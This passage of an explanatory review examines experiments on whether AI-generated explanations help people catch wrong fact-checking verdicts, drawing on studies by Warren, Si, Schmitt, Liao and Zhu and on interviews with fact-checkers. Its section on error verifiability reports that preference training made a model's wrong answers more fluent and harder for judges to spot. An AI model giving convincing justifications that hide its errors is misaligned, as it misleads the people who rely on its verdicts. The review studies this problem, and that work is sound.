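Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the predictions successfully. Their design can't establish this, because every group had the evidence. They would have needed a group that saw the explanations without the evidence.

The choice people faced also affects what the 35.7% means. In a pilot, people judged whether each claim was true or false, and several focused on the evidence and ignored the system. Warren and colleagues changed the question to draw attention back to the prediction. With the new question, a person could avoid a wrong prediction just by being cautious, without noticing any error. Caution could also be sensible when the prediction was right, for example when the system reported a certainty of only 31%.

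Warren and colleagues edited the model's explanations to match in structure and length, and added details where the model had not explained its certainty as instructed. These edits make the groups easier to compare, but a working system would show its readers the unedited text.

The eight claims include only two for each combination of right or wrong prediction and high or low certainty, so one unusual claim can affect a result considerably. Several of the wrong predictions were also easy to catch for anyone who read the evidence. One was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but the first document says "not all tea bags". Another was that Lagan Valley is not one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, but the second document says "it is fair to say" that it is.

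For the claim about tea bags, the uncertainty explanation gave three reasons, all against the system's own verdict. The verdict explanation was more misleading because it quoted the document's statement that the "vast majority" of brands use plastic but left out the exceptions.

### Why the two experiments disagree

When GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, people who saw only its explanation accepted the verdict 65% of the time, compared with 36% in the newer experiment. Access to evidence might explain the difference, and Si and colleagues tested its effect directly. People who saw the evidence paragraphs beside the explanation still accepted the wrong verdict 57% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. They did worse than people who saw only the paragraphs, so the explanation may have influenced how they read the evidence.

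Access to evidence can therefore account for only part of the gap. The amount of reading probably matters too. Si and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs averaging 188 words, or almost 1,900 words in total, while Warren and colleagues supplied two short excerpts that often stated the answer. For about a fifth of Si and colleagues' claims, the paragraphs also lacked at least one sentence needed to judge the claim.

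The newer explanations quoted specific parts of the evidence, which makes a misreading easier to find. People could also see a certainty score and decline to use a prediction without choosing the opposite verdict. Neither experiment separates the effects of these factors.

### Trust, preference and performance

Many studies ask people whether they like or trust an explanation, which is easier to measure than whether it helps them. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) tested a news-checking tool on 406 crowd workers and journalists. One version gave only a truthfulness rating, another added highlights and a readability score, and the third added free-text explanations. Participants found both kinds of explanation clearer and more useful than the rating alone.

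Median accuracy was highest with free-text explanations for both crowd workers and journalists, but accuracy with these explanations also varied much more from person to person. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations did not consistently improve performance and could make people overconfident. Experts wrote the free-text explanations using material from the fact-checking site Snopes, so a language model's explanations might do worse.

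In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied trust by showing 291 US adults simulated social media posts that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had supposedly marked as false. Each label came with a reference to contradicting information, a warning about suspicious wording, or no explanation.

People trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally in a study by Liao and colleagues, according to the Penn State news article *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026). They saw AI as objective and precise but lacking human judgment, and these views offset each other. They also preferred some explanation to none. People understood the evidence-based approach better than the warnings about wording, but it was also more likely to make them think AI lacks human judgment. Multi-hop explanations are evidence-based,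 so they may raise the same doubts. Doubt could be useful if it led people to check the evidence, but the study measured trust, which doesn't show whether anyone caught more errors.

*Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) reports an experiment with 526 people in which describing how a fact-checker works narrowed the gap between political groups in how credible they found it. Attributing the check to AI did not make it more effective.

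Confidence ratings were a poor guide to performance in Warren and colleagues' experiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average confidence in their decisions was between 5.6 and 5.8 when the system's prediction was wrong and between 5.8 and 5.9 when it was right. The results on trust are harder to use because they contradict each other. Across all participants, those who trusted the system more followed it more often (correlation 0.425), but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative. The groups' averages are too similar for both results to be right, so one probably has the wrong sign.

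### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Professionals need an explanation they can check and defend in print. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in 2024. Nine raised replicability. They wanted to know which sources a tool had searched, which search terms it had used, and why it had chosen its evidence, so that they and their readers could repeat the check.

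They also wanted explanations to point to the exact passage or video frame that mattered. Several found certainty scores unhelpful, and one asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean. Another said he would rather know why the tool was uncertain, for example because a report's author had often had papers retracted. The researchers add that a tool should name any missing information so that a fact-checker can ask an expert for it.

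One interviewee described an editorial rule that amounts to sufficiency. The numbered arguments in the summary at the top of an article must "completely justify" the conclusion, and if they don't, the team goes back to work. Minimality mattered less to them, and *Show Me the Work* argues that developers shouldn't cut details needed for replication just to make an explanation shorter.

Interviewees disagreed on whether explanations should be faithful to how the tool reached its verdict. Some wanted clear clues they could show readers, even if the tool had worked differently. Another worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". One journalist described research as chaotic and the published article as a step-by-step story, so even a gold explanation from a fact-checking site may leave out much of how its author reached the verdict.

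Where they can, these professionals also use court documents, official statistics and original recordings instead of secondary sources. They would therefore treat a sound explanation based on Wikipedia as a lead rather than as evidence they could publish.

Interviews show what people want, which may not be what helps them. The 2026 experiment tested one thing interviewees had asked for, explanations of the reasons behind the uncertainty, and found no clear benefit. Some participants found these explanations contradictory or hard to follow. However, the participants were not fact-checkers, who might make better use of the same information.

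### Measuring whether errors show

In April 2026, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, proposed a measure of how well a model's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this property *error verifiability*. A judge first decides whether an answer is right without seeing the justification, and another judgment is then made with it. The first judgment divides the answers into four groups:

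| | Judged correctly without the justification | Judged incorrectly without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | The justification should not create doubt | The justification should remove doubt |
| **Answer is wrong** | The justification should not hide the error | The justification should expose the error |

Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the judgment without the justification is correct, and $c_j$ the same for the judgment with it. The score is the average accuracy across the four groups:

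$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=0}^{1}\sum_{b=0}^{1} P(c_j = 1 \mid G = g,\ c_0 = b)$$

A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time has an accuracy of 90% but a $v_{\text{bal}}$ of 0.5, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy would also give this judge 0.5. The extra split in $v_{\text{bal}}$ keeps the score from depending mainly on answers that were easy to judge anyway.

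Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rest of the evaluation used LLM judges, whose agreement with the students was moderate ($\kappa$ of about 0.5).

Making models more accurate did not make their errors easier to see. During training, the small open model Tulu 3.1 8B became up to 56 points more accurate on school maths problems, but $v_{\text{bal}}$ barely changed. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, its score on wrong answers that had already fooled the judge fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent text makes errors harder to notice.

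The most accurate of the seven models tested also tended to have some of the lowest scores. This comparison is less clear, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions. Splitting the answers by the first judgment only partly corrects for this.

Simpler wording and a more formal style did not reliably help, and neither did expressing doubt about the answers in which the model had least confidence. Two other methods did, both of which added information:

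- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares an answer with several alternative answers to the same question and rewrites the justification to point out disagreements. It raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.024 to 0.083 on two sets of maths problems, but results on factual questions were mixed.
- **Oracle-rephrase** splits the justification into separate statements, has a stronger model check each one, and marks any problems in the text. It raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086 on two sets of factual questions.

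The second method is closer to fact-checking, but its notes partly give the judge another checker's assessment. A developer with access to a stronger checker might do better to use that checker for the verdict as well. Zhu and colleagues also measured the gains with LLM judges and did not test whether the rewritten justifications help people.

### What a longer chain asks of the reader

None of these experiments used claims built as chains of Wikipedia articles. Si and colleagues came closest by choosing claims that needed at least two Wikipedia sentences, but both sentences could come from the same article. In Warren and colleagues' materials, the Lagan Valley claim has something like a bridge, because the woodland figures are for the council area of Lisburn and Castlereagh. But the second document also states the conclusion, so participants didn't have to make the connection themselves.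 The maths solutions that Zhu and colleagues used can have many steps, but they don't draw on separate passages.

To check the explanation of the John Mayer claim, a reader has to open three articles and confirm that the record and label are the same throughout. If one hop is wrong and the reader opens only one article at random, the chance of opening the one that reveals the error falls from a half with two hops to a quarter with four. People opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation, even with only two short documents to read.

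A missing hop is harder to notice because readers have no statement or passage to check. They may also fill the gap from their own knowledge, as some did in Krishna and colleagues' test.

Reading the evidence may not reveal a wrong bridge entity either. If an explanation of the Ford Fusion claim gives the date of the European car with the same name and cites the article about that car, the article will confirm every word. Readers could see the tea bag and Lagan Valley errors because the documents contradicted the verdict, but here they would have to notice that the article is about a different car from the one in the claim.
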